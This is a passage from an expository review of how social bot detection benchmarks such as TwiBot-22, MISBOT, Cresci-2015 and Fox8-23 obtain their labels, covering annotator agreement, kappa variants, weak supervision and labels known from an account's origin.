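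The researchers required only a 10% overlap between annotators, so many labels may be one person's opinion. Annotators who labelled the same accounts agreed 75% of the time, and less often about accounts that the detector had scored as bot-like. The researchers removed accounts that the volunteers marked "undecided". The public list has 2,573 accounts, which suggests that they removed up to 14% of the original sample for this reason.

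In Gilani-2017, four undergraduates reviewed every account over a month. Using a fixed definition, they labelled an account a bot if it "consistently involves automation over the observed period". They saw each account's profile, how often it tweeted, whether it replied to people, and which apps it had posted from. The list of apps is better evidence than anything in a biography because it can show that posts were sent through Twitter's programming interface.

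All four students agreed on about 87% of accounts overall, and on between 81% and 96% depending on how popular the accounts were. This is far higher than the 75% in Varol-2017, even though it is harder for four people to agree than two. The definition and the app data probably helped. But Varol and colleagues had also made their task harder by taking as many accounts from the middle of the score range as from the ends. The students also settled disputed cases by discussion, and it is unclear from the paper whether the percentages describe their judgments before or after it.

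Percentages like these can mislead because annotators will sometimes agree by luck. Kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of accounts on which the annotators agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give. Suppose that two annotators, Ana and Ben, label 1,000 accounts. They agree on 90% of them, and each calls 10% bots:

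| | Ben: "bot" | Ben: "human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: "bot" | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Ana: "human" | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Cohen's kappa, the most familiar version, estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator used each label. If Ana and Ben had assigned their labels at random, both would have chosen "bot" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of accounts and "human" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Chance agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

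Randolph's kappa, also called free-marginal kappa, assumes instead that annotators who guess choose each label equally often. With two labels, p_e is 0.5, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

For the same 1,000 pairs of judgments, Cohen's kappa is 0.44 and Randolph's is 0.80. On the scale quoted in *Characterizing the roles of bots during the COVID-19 infodemic on Twitter* (2020), the first is "moderate" agreement and the second is on the border between "substantial" and "near perfect". The annotators agreed on only 50 of the 150 accounts that at least one of them called bots. Cohen's kappa is low because of this disagreement about bots, the rare class, while Randolph's is high because the annotators agreed that 850 accounts were human. For a bot dataset, the disagreement about bots usually matters more.

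A reader therefore has to check which version of kappa a paper used, and the name the paper gives is not always reliable. *A Weakly Supervised Approach for Classifying Stance in Twitter Replies* (2021) reports a "Cohen's kappa" of 0.89 for three labels, but sets chance agreement at one third, which is Randolph's method. Varol and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.41 with 75% agreement. Randolph's formula would give 0.50 for the same agreement if "bot" and "human" were the only answers. *TwiBot-22* uses Randolph's version for its experts, so its results are not comparable with Varol and colleagues' 0.41.

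### Agreement without accuracy

Annotators can agree closely and still be wrong about which accounts are automated. For *Towards Automatic Bot Detection in Twitter for Health-related Tasks* (2019), two professional annotators labelled users from a database of tweets by people who had announced a pregnancy. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.93 on the 1,000 accounts that both judged. They had an easy rule to apply, since a "bot" was any account that did not appear to post personal information, but that rule would make a charity's account a bot even if an employee typed every tweet.

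High agreement between labellers can also be mistaken for evidence that a detector is reliable. In *Characterizing the roles of bots during the COVID-19 infodemic on Twitter*, two workers judged 200 accounts that a detector had already classified, half of them as bots. Their kappa was 0.68, which the paper takes as a sign that the detector's cut-off was reliable. But this kappa only measures how well the workers agreed with each other, and it could be just as high if both had disagreed with the detector about most of the accounts.

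Varol and colleagues compared their volunteer annotators with a detector and found 79% agreement and a kappa of 0.5. The volunteers agreed with the detector slightly more often than with one another. Agreement figures don't show whether both were usually right or both relied on the same superficial signs.

### How well people recognise bots

Hays and colleagues point out that neither the datasets nor the wider literature provides robust evidence that people are good at telling bots from humans. Experiments on human judgment have mostly looked at one possible source of error, a tendency to see political opponents as bots.

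Wischnewski (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Misinformation on social media*, includes one of these experiments, which she ran with three colleagues in July 2020. They showed 151 Americans 24 invented Twitter profiles, half of them Democratic and half Republican. Each had ten posts. The researchers varied the timing and content of the posts and the profile picture to make some profiles look like bots, some like humans and some ambiguous. Participants rated every profile on a scale from 0 (bot) to 100 (human). The average ratings were:

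| Profile designed to look | Same politics as participant | Opposing politics |
|---|---|---|
| Like a bot | 39.7 | 31.6 |
| Ambiguous | 57.4 | 52.4 |
| Like a human | 76.6 | 70.4 |

Profiles with opposing politics seemed less human in every row. The gaps of five to eight points are statistically significant in a direct comparison of averages. But the overall effect of politics disappeared once the researchers accounted for age, knowledge of bots, time spent on social media and other characteristics. Participants who already knew about social bots and those who spent more time on social media still showed a stronger bias. The abstract of the published version, *Disagree?* (2021), therefore limits the finding to people who are more familiar with Twitter.

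That limit is not very reassuring for benchmarks, since researchers look for annotators who know the platform. TwiBot-20, for example, required active Twitter users. However, the bias was too small to move any average across the midpoint of the scale. If it affects annotators in the same way, it would mainly change the labels of borderline accounts.

In a follow-up by Wischnewski and colleagues, 223 American Twitter users saw 18 profiles and again rated those that shared their politics as more human. According to Wischnewski, *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (Yan and colleagues, 2021) also found this bias. *Not our kind of crowd!* (2025) asked 619 people to tell human profiles from bots and found that their partisan leanings explained systematic errors. Hays and colleagues conclude from earlier research of this kind that human annotators are systematically biased. That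 goes a little further than the experiments described here, which tested ordinary users without a labelling guide. The risk is greatest for datasets about elections, where partisan annotators could label too many real people on the other side as bots.

Wischnewski and colleagues suspect that some people use "bot" as an insult for accounts they disagree with. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but it is a problem for labels collected from the public. In *You Are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner studied accusations that Twitter users made against each other, which researchers without ground truth might be tempted to use as labels. If many accusers are only expressing disagreement, a dataset built from such accusations would partly record who argued with whom.

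These experiments on political bias can't show how accurate annotators are. Wischnewski and colleagues invented all their profiles and chose the "bot" designs because people in a preliminary test had taken similar profiles for bots. Participants' success in telling the types apart therefore shows that people share an idea of what a bot looks like, but not that the idea matches real bots.

To measure how accurately people label accounts, researchers need accounts whose origin they already know. Gilani and colleagues describe an older field experiment in which researchers ran their own bot on aNobii, a social network for readers. Many users mistook it for a person, but unlike annotators, they were not looking for bots. *Are Deep Learning-Generated Social Media Profiles Indistinguishable from Real Profiles?* (2022) comes closer to the annotator's task by using both AI-generated and genuine profiles.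 But it showed only a few elements of each account, and all the profiles were of white men. Annotators can usually read an account's past tweets, which gives them more chances to notice something odd, so results from such limited profiles would not tell us how accurate benchmark labels are.

### Recommended practice

Cresci and colleagues recommend that several annotators label each account independently, using a consistent definition of a bot and a public rubric. The definition prevents annotators from changing their standards between accounts. Cresci and colleagues accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of changing their standards by sometimes ignoring suspended accounts and sometimes counting them as human. The rubric lets other researchers see how the annotators treated a news feed or a scheduled post, and decide whether the labels suit their own detector.

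None of the three datasets meets the whole standard. Varol-2017 had no rubric. Gilani-2017 had a clear definition and four opinions on every account, but a persuasive student could have swayed the others in the final discussion. TwiBot-20 had five annotators and a written guide, but then added other tests, so an account may be labelled "human" because it had a badge, because it answered a message, or because four annotators thought it was human.

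Benchmarks would lose fewer ambiguous cases if they published every annotator's vote. If TwiBot-20 included the five votes for each account, researchers could keep the disputed accounts and score detectors on them separately. A three-to-two split would still show only how unsure the annotators were, not how automated the account is, which is what Cresci and colleagues want labels to show.

Where annotators work may also affect their labels. Najafi, Uluturk and Varol (2026) argue in *Social-Annotate* that moving posts into a separate form or spreadsheet can add or remove biases, because annotators no longer see the platform's layout and ordering. Their browser extension puts the questions on the social media page itself and can rewrite or censor posts before annotators see them. Researchers could use that feature to hide signs of an account's politics, though in a dataset about an election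 this would also hide much of the evidence.

Better labelling procedures reduce careless and inconsistent labels, but they don't give annotators information that the public profile lacks. If a bot's profile and posts look just like a person's, five independent annotators with an excellent rubric will all label it human, and their agreement, as measured by kappa, will be high.

Hand labelling is also slow. Appen's workers took about 33 days to make TwiBot-20's 63,816 judgments. At that pace, five judgments on each of the million accounts in TwiBot-22 would take about seven years. The largest datasets, including TwiBot-22 and the Weibo dataset MISBOT, therefore get most of their labels from rules and models.

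## Labels given by rules and models

Hand labelling is slow and expensive. In *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?*, Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024) report that they paid crowdworkers 60,000 yuan (about $8,400) to judge 100,000 Weibo accounts three times each for MISBOT. The work took about 60 days.

MISBOT and TwiBot-22 use weak supervision instead of labelling every account by hand. People label a small sample of accounts, and rules and trained models extend the labelling to the rest.

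### How weak supervision combines votes

TwiBot-22's creators used Snorkel, a program that Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) developed for labelling many kinds of data. Its users write labelling functions, small programs that either label an item or abstain. A labelling function can be a keyword rule, a check against an outside list, or a trained classifier that isn't good enough to use alone. Snorkel estimates how reliable each function is and gives more weight to the more reliable ones.

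Here is how three invented rules might vote on one account:

| Rule | Vote | Estimated reliability | Odds in favour of its vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets contain spam phrases | Bot | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| Account is over five years old | Human | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Profile has a biography | Human | 65% | 1.86 to 1 |

A simple majority would label the account human, but weighting the votes reverses the result. If the rules make unrelated mistakes and bots are as common as humans, the odds that the account is a bot are 9 / (1.5 × 1.86), or about 3.2 to 1, which is a probability of 76%. If only 14% of accounts are bots, as in TwiBot-22, the same three votes give a probability of 34%.

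Snorkel estimates reliability without knowing any correct answers, by looking at how often the rules agree with one another. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of accounts that two rules get right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

which can be rearranged as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

In the example, the spam rule would agree with the age rule on 58% of accounts and with the biography rule on 62%, while the age and biography rules would agree on 53%. The left-hand side of the equation is 0.16, 0.24 and 0.06 for these three pairs. For the spam rule, (2a − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.24 / 0.06 = 0.64, so 2a − 1 is 0.8 and the rule is right 90% of the time. The other two reliabilities can be calculated the same way, provided the rules do better than chance. Snorkel handles many more rules, some of which abstain, so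 it searches numerically for the best-fitting reliabilities.

The method can fail badly when rules make the same mistakes. Ratner and colleagues give an extreme example with ten rules. Five always vote the same way and are right only half the time, while the other five make independent mistakes and are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the first five are always right and the other five are right only half the time. Snorkel can look for correlated pairs of rules and correct for them, but *TwiBot-22* does not mention this correction in its description of the labelling.

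Snorkel's labels are meant for training. Ratner and colleagues assume that users will test their models on a separate, hand-labelled set, where a model that has learned the rules' mistakes will score lower. TwiBot-22 uses machine-made labels for its test accounts as well as its training accounts.

### How TwiBot-22 got its labels

The labelling had seven steps:

1. The creators picked 1,000 accounts at random. Seventeen researchers from their own group judged them, with five looking at each account and answering "human", "bot" or "not sure". The majority decided. All 17 used Twitter actively and had run experiments on TwiBot-20.
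2. The creators set aside 200 of these accounts for checking and kept 800 for training.
3. They wrote eight rules by hand, using signs such as spam keywords, a verified badge and tweets marked as sensitive.
4. They trained seven classifiers on the 800 accounts. Three used profile features such as follower count and name length. The other four were neural networks, three of which also used the follow network.
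5. For each classifier, they threw out the 40% of predictions that it was least certain about.
6. Snorkel combined the remaining votes into a probability for each account.
7. They trained a final neural network on these probabilities, and its output became the label.

The fifth step measures uncertainty as entropy, −(p log p + q log q), where *p* and *q* are the classifier's probabilities for "human" and "bot". Entropy is 0.69 when a classifier is split evenly and 0.20 when it is 95% sure. A discarded prediction counts as an abstention, but the final network still labels all million accounts, including those on which most classifiers abstained. TwiBot-20 dropped the accounts that its annotators could not settle. Keeping such accounts makes TwiBot-22 a more complete sample of the accounts its creators collected, but it also makes some of the test labels close to guesses.

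*TwiBot-22* reports how the labels changed when its creators removed one rule or classifier at a time and reran the labelling. Removing the verified-badge rule changed only 0.5% of labels. Most other removals changed between 4% and 6%, and the changes fell heavily on the bots, which are a minority of the accounts. Without AdaBoost, one of the profile-based classifiers, 39% of the accounts labelled as bots would have been labelled as human. Without R-GCN, one of the graph networks, about 54,000 more accounts would have been labelled as bots, on top of some 127,000. A large share of the bot labels therefore depended on the choice of classifiers.

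### How accurate the labels are

On the 200 accounts set aside for checking, the finished labels matched the researchers' judgments 90.5% of the time, or on 181 accounts. With so few accounts, the margin of error is considerable:

0.905 ± 1.96 × √(0.905 × 0.095 / 200) = 0.905 ± 0.041

The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 86% to 95%. It accounts only for sampling error, not for possible mistakes by the researchers.

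*TwiBot-22* concludes that its labels are considerably better than TwiBot-20's by comparing this figure, 90.5%, with the 80% pass mark that Feng and colleagues set for their workers. That pass mark did not measure label accuracy. Veit and Lones (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection*, nevertheless report the comparison as a finding, writing that TwiBot-22's labels "were found to be 10.5% more accurate than TwiBot-20", where 10.5 is 90.5 minus 80.

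A better comparison is with the majority-class baseline. The share of bots among the 1,000 accounts can be worked out from another test in *TwiBot-22*, which scored six detectors against the researchers' labels. A detector's errors consist of missed bots and wrongly flagged humans, so its scores fix the share of bots:

share of bots = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

SGBot, a detector that uses profile features, had 91.9% accuracy, 76.2% precision and 34.5% recall. These scores imply that 10.7% of the accounts were bots, as do the scores of two other detectors. Calling every account human would have matched the researchers' judgments about 89% of the time, one or two percentage points less than the finished labels did. SGBot matched those judgments slightly more often than the finished labels did, but it missed about two thirds of the bots.

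The labels could still be good. An accuracy of 90.5% could mean that they identify most of the bots and wrongly flag a few humans, or that they identify very few bots. Balanced accuracy would distinguish these cases, but the estimate would be rough because only about 21 of the 200 accounts were bots. The dataset has 139,943 bot labels, but if 10.7% of the 800 training accounts were bots, the seven classifiers learned to recognize bots from only about 85 examples.

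The creators also compared the two datasets directly in a separate study. They drew 500 accounts at random from each and asked six researchers who knew the field, most of whom had published on it, to rate them on a five-point scale from "definitely bot" to "definitely human". Three researchers rated each account. The researchers agreed more often with TwiBot-22's labels than with the other dataset's, and they also agreed more with one another about TwiBot-22's accounts.

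This is much better evidence than the 80% comparison because the same people judged both datasets by the same method. But high accuracy is easier to reach when one class is very common, and about 86% of the accounts in TwiBot-22 are labelled human, against 44% in TwiBot-20. The study's measure of agreement, Randolph's kappa, also tends to be higher on lopsided samples. An F1 score for the bots would be less affected by this imbalance. The paper does report an F1 score, but only in a bar chart, and doesn't explain how it treated the "not sure" answers.

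### Graph networks as labellers and contestants

Three graph networks, GCN, GAT and R-GCN, helped to label TwiBot-22. Each describes an account partly by its neighbours in the follow network. GCN gives all neighbours equal weight, GAT learns how much weight to give each, and R-GCN treats different kinds of link separately. *TwiBot-22* also ranks detectors on the dataset. The most accurate is BotRGCN, which is built on R-GCN, followed by GAT and GCN. All three receive account information in the same form as the labelling networks.

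Testing a graph-based detector against labels that come partly from a graph network is circular. If a real person follows many bots, perhaps to study them, the network used for labelling might classify the person as a bot and contribute to a wrong label. A graph-based detector is likely to make the same mistake, which the benchmark counts as a success. If another detector uses the person's tweets to classify them correctly as human, the benchmark counts that as an error.

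The ranking of the graph networks fits this explanation. On TwiBot-20, whose labels came mainly from people, GCN ranked thirteenth for accuracy and GAT eighth. HGT, a graph network that was not used to label TwiBot-22, ranked first on TwiBot-20 but twelfth on TwiBot-22. A difference between the two datasets' follow networks could also have changed the ranking, for instance if simpler graph networks work better on TwiBot-22's data.

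Circularity can't fully explain why graph-based detectors do best on TwiBot-22, because they also did best on TwiBot-20, which was labelled without graph networks. Using the same kind of model as one of the labelling classifiers also doesn't guarantee a high score. The seven classifiers used to label TwiBot-22 included a random forest, but SGBot, which is a random forest, has an F1 of only 0.37 on that benchmark. Even BotRGCN reaches just 0.58, so it is far from reproducing the labelling process perfectly.

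The test on the researchers' labels gives more direct evidence. The creators trained six detectors on TwiBot-22's machine-made labels and scored them on the 1,000 accounts from the first step of the labelling, then on 500 accounts from the later study:

| Detector | Main input | F1 on machine-made labels | F1 on researchers' labels (1,000 accounts) | F1 on researchers' labels (500 accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
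| BotRGCN | Graph network | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| GAT | Graph network | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| RGT | Graph network | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| SGBot | Profile features | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Friendship preference | Profile and follower features | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| BotHunter | Profile and activity features | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

GAT was far ahead of SGBot on the machine-made labels, but the two were level on the first set of researchers' labels and close on the second. The gap in recall, the share of bots a detector finds, also narrowed, and recall doesn't depend on how common bots are. GAT found 44% of the machine-labelled bots and SGBot found 24%. Among the 1,000 accounts labelled by people, GAT found 37% of the bots and SGBot found 34%. One would expect this if much of GAT's advantage came from resembling the machine labeller.

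BotRGCN kept its lead, which suggests real skill. But for the 1,000 accounts, the formula for the share of bots gives 19% using BotRGCN's figures and 11% using those of SGBot, BotHunter and GAT. Either the creators scored BotRGCN on different accounts or the table contains an error. F1 tends to be higher when bots are more common, so the mismatch raises BotRGCN's score. With 11% bots and the same rates of correctly identifying bots and humans, its F1 would be about 0.61. That would still be the highest of the six if the accounts were otherwise similar.

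A sharper test would use only the accounts on which the machine-made label and the researchers' label differ. At 90.5% agreement, that should be about 95 of the 1,000 accounts. On these, a detector that has learned to copy the labeller will mostly match the machine-made labels, while one that can really recognise bots will match the researchers' labels more often. The creators could also rebuild the labels without any of the three graph networks, retrain every detector and see whether the ranking changes. Their own removal test took out one network at a time, so the other two could compensate, and it counted changed labels instead of changes in the detectors' scores.

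### MISBOT

MISBOT covers Weibo accounts that reposted, commented on or liked true and false posts. Its lead author also worked on both TwiBot datasets. Labelling began with a much larger hand-labelled sample. Wan and colleagues recruited 315 annotators, each of whom judged 1,000 randomly chosen accounts and 20 test accounts that were obviously bots or humans. The 300 who got more than 80% of the test accounts right counted as reliable. Three of them judged each account, and the majority decided its label.

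These annotators averaged 94% on the obvious accounts, but on the ordinary ones their average Fleiss' kappa was only 0.43. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators and, like Cohen's, takes account of how common each label is.

The written guide may have contributed to the disagreement. It told annotators who were unsure that "the first impression is the most important". Its signs of a bot included posting mostly about one celebrity, which real fans also do, and posting a lot of unverified, negative information. The second sign is a strange choice for a dataset about bots and misinformation because it could link the two by definition. However, bots made up a slightly smaller share of the accounts reposting false posts (29.3% on average) than of those reposting true ones (31.1%).

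After removing inactive accounts, Wan and colleagues had 48,536 labelled accounts, 37% of them bots. They trained 11 detectors on most of these and kept the four that were at least 80% accurate on a separate portion. Two used an account's posts, and two combined text with profile features. The researchers adjusted each detector's confidence to match how often it was right, then averaged the four probabilities. The combined labeller agreed with the annotators on 85% of the test accounts, compared with a majority-class baseline of 63%. Its precision was 83% and its recall 76%.

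Wan and colleagues describe MISBOT's 85% as higher than the figures for TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22, but the reported figure for TwiBot-22 is 90.5%. The raw percentages are also a poor way to compare the labellers, because their baselines differ. MISBOT's labeller beat its baseline by 22 points on several thousand accounts, while TwiBot-22's labeller beat its baseline by one or two points on 200 accounts.

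The labeller then labelled 16% of 411,635 new accounts as bots. This share is much lower than in the hand-labelled sample, and when bots are rarer, false alarms make up more of the flagged accounts. In the test, the labeller wrongly flagged about 9% of humans. If it did the same on the new accounts, about half of MISBOT's bot labels would be wrong.

A final check suggests that the labels are better than this. One expert judged 50 accounts labelled as bots and 50 labelled as human. Cohen's kappa between the expert and the labeller was 0.74, which for an even split means they agreed on 87 accounts. Even if all 13 disagreements were about supposed bots, the expert would have confirmed 37 of the 50. The check is weaker evidence about missed bots, because each of the 50 accounts labelled as human stands for almost 7,000 in the dataset, so a single mistake among them could represent thousands of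 undetected bots.

None of MISBOT's labellers was a graph network, because data on an account's neighbours is hard to get on Weibo. MISBOT therefore avoids TwiBot-22's problem, but it has a similar one with text. A new detector that reads posts with BERT or DeBERTa would have an unfair advantage on MISBOT, because those language models were used in the labelling.

### DualDet and inherited labels

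Machine-made labels can also pass into new benchmarks. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DualDet*, built a dataset for studying bots and political opinions together, using 124,802 accounts from TwiBot-22 that had tweeted about Joe Biden, Donald Trump or vaccines. Eight annotators labelled the opinions of 22,906 of these accounts. Two people judged each account independently, and their kappa was at least 0.90 on every topic.

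DualDet's bot labels came from TwiBot-22, whose final neural network produced each one. That network was trained on Snorkel's combination of eight rules and seven classifiers, and the classifiers had been trained on 17 researchers' opinions about 800 accounts. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may contain noise, but also call them a reliable foundation with an "expert-verified accuracy of 90.5%". No expert verified the labels in DualDet. The figure comes from the 200 accounts drawn at random from all of TwiBot-22, few of which are likely to have tweeted about these three topics.

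Some of DualDet's findings could be partly due to how TwiBot-22 was labelled. Niu and colleagues report that bots repeat a smaller set of words than humans do. But TwiBot-22's rules used spam keywords to identify bots, so accounts that repeated those words were more likely to be labelled as bots.

The same caution applies to the comparison of detectors, in which graph networks did best and older language models such as GPT-3.5 did worse. Niu and colleagues conclude that information about an account's connections is crucial. But the graph networks had access to the follow links that helped to produce the labels, while the language models relied mainly on text. Copying the labeller is unlikely to fully explain the graph networks' lead, however, because GCN and GAT, which had helped with the labelling, did worse on DualDet than HGT and RGT, which had no part in the labelling.

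Niu and colleagues say they report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for bots and the F1 for humans. On the Biden accounts, they give BotRGCN a macro-F1 of 0.28 and an accuracy of 92%. These figures cannot both be right, because at that accuracy the F1 for humans would be about 0.96 and the average at least 0.48. The graph networks' figures are probably F1 scores for bots alone, while the language models' figures look like true averages. If so, the graph networks' lead is larger than the table shows, but it is still measured against labels produced partly by graph networks.

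## Labels known from where the account came from

Annotators and trained models both judge an account by how it looks. Researchers can skip that judgement if they know where the account came from, for instance because they bought or built it. Knowing the origin matters most for bots that look human. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 crowdsourcing test in which annotators correctly labelled fewer than 24% of the social spambots they saw.

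An account labelled "bot" because of its origin may not have been run by software. A receipt proves only that somebody sold a follow, and a platform's removal notice shows only that the company linked the account to a campaign.

### Decoys and purchases

The bots in Caverlee-2011 are accounts that contacted decoy accounts, which researchers ran on Twitter for about eight months from December 2009. Ordinary users have little reason to contact an unknown account with nothing to offer, so one that does is probably spamming. But a person can spam by hand, and the researchers still needed software and human review to sort the accounts.

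Decoys miss bots that don't approach strangers, such as fake followers waiting for a customer. Decoys also tend to catch young accounts. Hays and colleagues found that very few of the spam bots in Caverlee-2011 were more than a month old when the collection began, perhaps because Twitter had already suspended older ones. A detector trained on this dataset can use the creation date as a shortcut.

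Fake followers are easy to buy. *Fame for sale* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2015) describes ordering 1,000 from each of three websites, for $19, $14 and $13, to build the Cresci-2015 dataset. Two vendors delivered more than promised (1,169 and 1,337). Twitter suspended 155 of the third vendor's accounts almost immediately, before the researchers could download them, so the dataset lacks some of the fakes that were easiest to catch. That left 3,351 fakes. One version of Cresci-2015 combines all of them with 1,950 human accounts, for a total of 5,301. Another has 3,900 accounts, because the researchers randomly drew 1,950 fakes to match the number of humans. Vendor-purchased-2019 is a later collection of followers from several such markets.

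Shah, Lamba and colleagues tested what buyers of followers get in *The Many Faces of Link Fraud* (2017). They created 16 empty Twitter accounts, checked that nobody followed them, and ordered 1,000 followers for each from eight vendors. Any follower that arrived afterwards was almost certainly bought.

Four of the vendors, which the paper calls "premium", only sold followers, and most of the followers they supplied were fake accounts. The other four, called "freemium", also gave free followers to anyone who handed over their Twitter password, then used these people's accounts to follow paying customers. Freemium followers are therefore genuine accounts apart from the purchased follows, so labelling them as bots would misdescribe most of their activity.

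Shah and colleagues classed two of the three vendors behind Cresci-2015 as premium, which makes the dataset's labels safer. Some doubt remains, because some followers from one of those two vendors, intertwitter, had verified badges in the later study. Shah and colleagues suspect these accounts were hijacked.

Each vendor received two orders, which allowed the researchers to estimate the size of its stock. If both orders are random draws from the same stock, then

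stock ≈ (size of first order × size of second order) / number of accounts in both

Two orders from the vendor devumi, of 1,360 and 1,354 accounts, shared only about 33 accounts, which implies a stock of roughly 56,000. The two orders from fastfollowerz, which also supplied Cresci-2015, were almost identical, so that vendor was apparently using the same thousand or so accounts for both customers.

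A thousand bought followers may all come from a single batch made in the same way. All the accounts from the seller devumi had their language set to US English and their location switched off, and a detector could learn these settings instead of anything general about fake followers. *Fame for sale* calls its collection "illustrative, and not exhaustive", since its vendors were found through an ordinary web search. Buying accounts also can't supply bots that aren't for sale, such as those a political group runs for itself.

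### Self-declared bots

Botwiki-2019 is a list of Twitter bots that identify themselves as bots, such as accounts that post generated art or announce world holidays. These labels are the hardest to dispute, since people rarely claim to be bots. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes a similar collection of 23 Twitter accounts that disclosed their use of text generators, including GPT-2, an early language model.

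Lists of self-declared bots leave out the accounts that worry most researchers, because operators who want to deceive people don't declare their bots. They can be used to test whether a detector recognises automation, but not whether it finds manipulation.

### Accounts that a platform removed

Twitter used to publish archives of accounts it had suspended for suspected involvement in influence operations. In *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) combined the archives of 26 operations, which Twitter had attributed to 16 state actors, with 303,000 control accounts. They found the controls by searching for other accounts that used the same hashtags as the suspended accounts on the same days, and downloaded up to 100 of each control account's posts from those days.

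The removal labels have the advantage that Twitter could draw on private data. But they record participation in a campaign, and Seckin and colleagues point out that participants may be people or software, with fake or hijacked profiles. The archives include accounts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, which made up 3,479 of the 8,275 removed accounts analysed in *Manufactured Divisiveness* (Ferrara, 2026). Russia's 2016 operation was run mostly by people, so training a detector on these accounts as bots would teach it to flag human propagandists, which may be useful but is a different task from detecting bots. For a hijacked account, the archive also includes whatever the real owner posted before losing control of it.

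Some of the removed accounts clearly used software. Each archived tweet names the app that posted it. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) studied these names in 43 operations. They found that 1,453 accounts in 12 campaigns used a family of 48 apps, all called "erased" followed by a number. The researchers think this was probably a service that different operators rented.

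Seckin and colleagues kept the app names in their datasets so that researchers could try to separate the automated accounts from the rest. The names are not fully reliable because some operators disguised their apps with names such as "Twitter for I phone 0".

A person's account can also be partly automated without the owner knowing. Pote and colleagues let one game from a family of online games access a test account. The game's app made the account follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts, with no notification. X has since stopped providing the app names and the archives, so nobody can extend this work to newer accounts.

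Some controls may be mislabelled. If an operation used the hashtag #crypto, the search for controls could bring in cryptocurrency spammers, who would then be labelled legitimate. A detector that correctly flagged them would be scored as wrong. The removed accounts also come with their full histories, which can span years, while each control has posts from only a few days. A detector could use that difference to tell the two groups apart without learning anything about manipulation.

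Ferrara stresses that the archives cover only operations that Twitter had already detected and attributed. Some of these operations are very small. The Bangladesh campaign in Seckin and colleagues' collection has 929 controls but only 11 removed accounts, which is too few to estimate reliably what share of such accounts a detector would find.

### Humans of known origin

Benchmarks need accounts known to be human as well as accounts known to be bots. In December 2012, researchers used the account @TheFakeProject to invite real people to follow it, and 574 accounts did so in 12 days. The researchers sent each one a link to a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, and the users of 469 accounts solved it. Those accounts became part of the human class in Cresci-2015.

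Solving a CAPTCHA only proves that a person was present once, so a cyborg could pass. *Fame for sale* notes that sellers of fake accounts use CAPTCHA-solving services, although a bot operator would have had little reason to pay for one here. The bigger weakness is that the volunteers were researchers, journalists and social media experts, mostly from Italy.

Two sociologists hand-labelled the other 1,481 humans in Cresci-2015, who had used an Italian election hashtag and were not given the puzzle. The researchers discarded any hashtag users who had no biography or picture, so a bare profile is a stronger sign of a fake in this dataset than on Twitter as a whole.

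The human accounts in Cresci-2017 belong to people who tweeted the word "earthquake" and then answered an automated account that replied to ask about their situation. This group is less self-selected than one recruited through an appeal for volunteers, but every human in the dataset has the same word in their tweets.

For Celebrity-2019, researchers picked verified celebrities by hand. As with TwiBot-20's verified accounts, verification shows who owns an account but not whether software posts for the owner. Celebrities also differ so much from ordinary users that a detector's results on them are a poor guide to how often it would flag an ordinary person by mistake.

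### Bots that posted refusal messages

Bots driven by language models are harder to collect because few of their operators admit to using one. Yang and Menczer found a group of them through their operators' mistakes. ChatGPT used to respond to some requests with a standard refusal containing the words "as an AI language model", and operators who posted its output without checking it sometimes tweeted this message.

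They built the Fox8-23 dataset in four steps:

1. They searched Twitter for the phrase from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts.
2. They checked 100 of these accounts by hand. About 76 seemed to be people sharing ChatGPT's replies, and the rest were probably bots.
3. Some of the likely bots kept linking to the same three websites, one of which was fox8.news, a site unrelated to the real news outlet at fox8.com. The researchers took all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three.
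4. They added 1,140 humans, 285 from each of four older datasets: Varol-2017, Gilani-2017, Midterm-2018 and Feedback-2019.

The evidence that the 1,140 accounts belong to one botnet is strong. On average, each followed 13 or 14 of the others. Two of them were about 12 times as likely to be linked by a reply as two accounts from the remaining search results. They used stolen selfies and mainly promoted cryptocurrency. It is less certain that ChatGPT wrote most of their posts. Yang and Menczer infer this from the refusals and the accounts' behaviour.

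This method only catches careless operators. They could have hidden the whole botnet by using a one-line filter to delete any post containing the phrase, choosing a model that never refuses, or sending only requests that gave the model no reason to refuse. Fox8-23 also doesn't cover all the careless operators. If the sample of 100 was typical, about 2,200 of the 9,112 accounts were bots, roughly twice the number in the dataset.

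The dataset's human accounts posted their tweets years before ChatGPT was released, so it can't have written them. But human annotators labelled these accounts, so some of the labels may be wrong, and the dataset has no people who post text from a language model. Such people made up about three quarters of the accounts that Yang and Menczer checked, and they are the people a text-based detector is most likely to mistake for bots.

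### Simulated bots

Researchers who build the bots themselves know which accounts are bots without relying on operators' mistakes. Qiao and colleagues note that ethical rules restrict releasing large numbers of disguised bots on a real platform, so they and others have turned to simulations. In the three datasets below, a language model wrote the bots' posts or profiles, and the human accounts come from real platforms.

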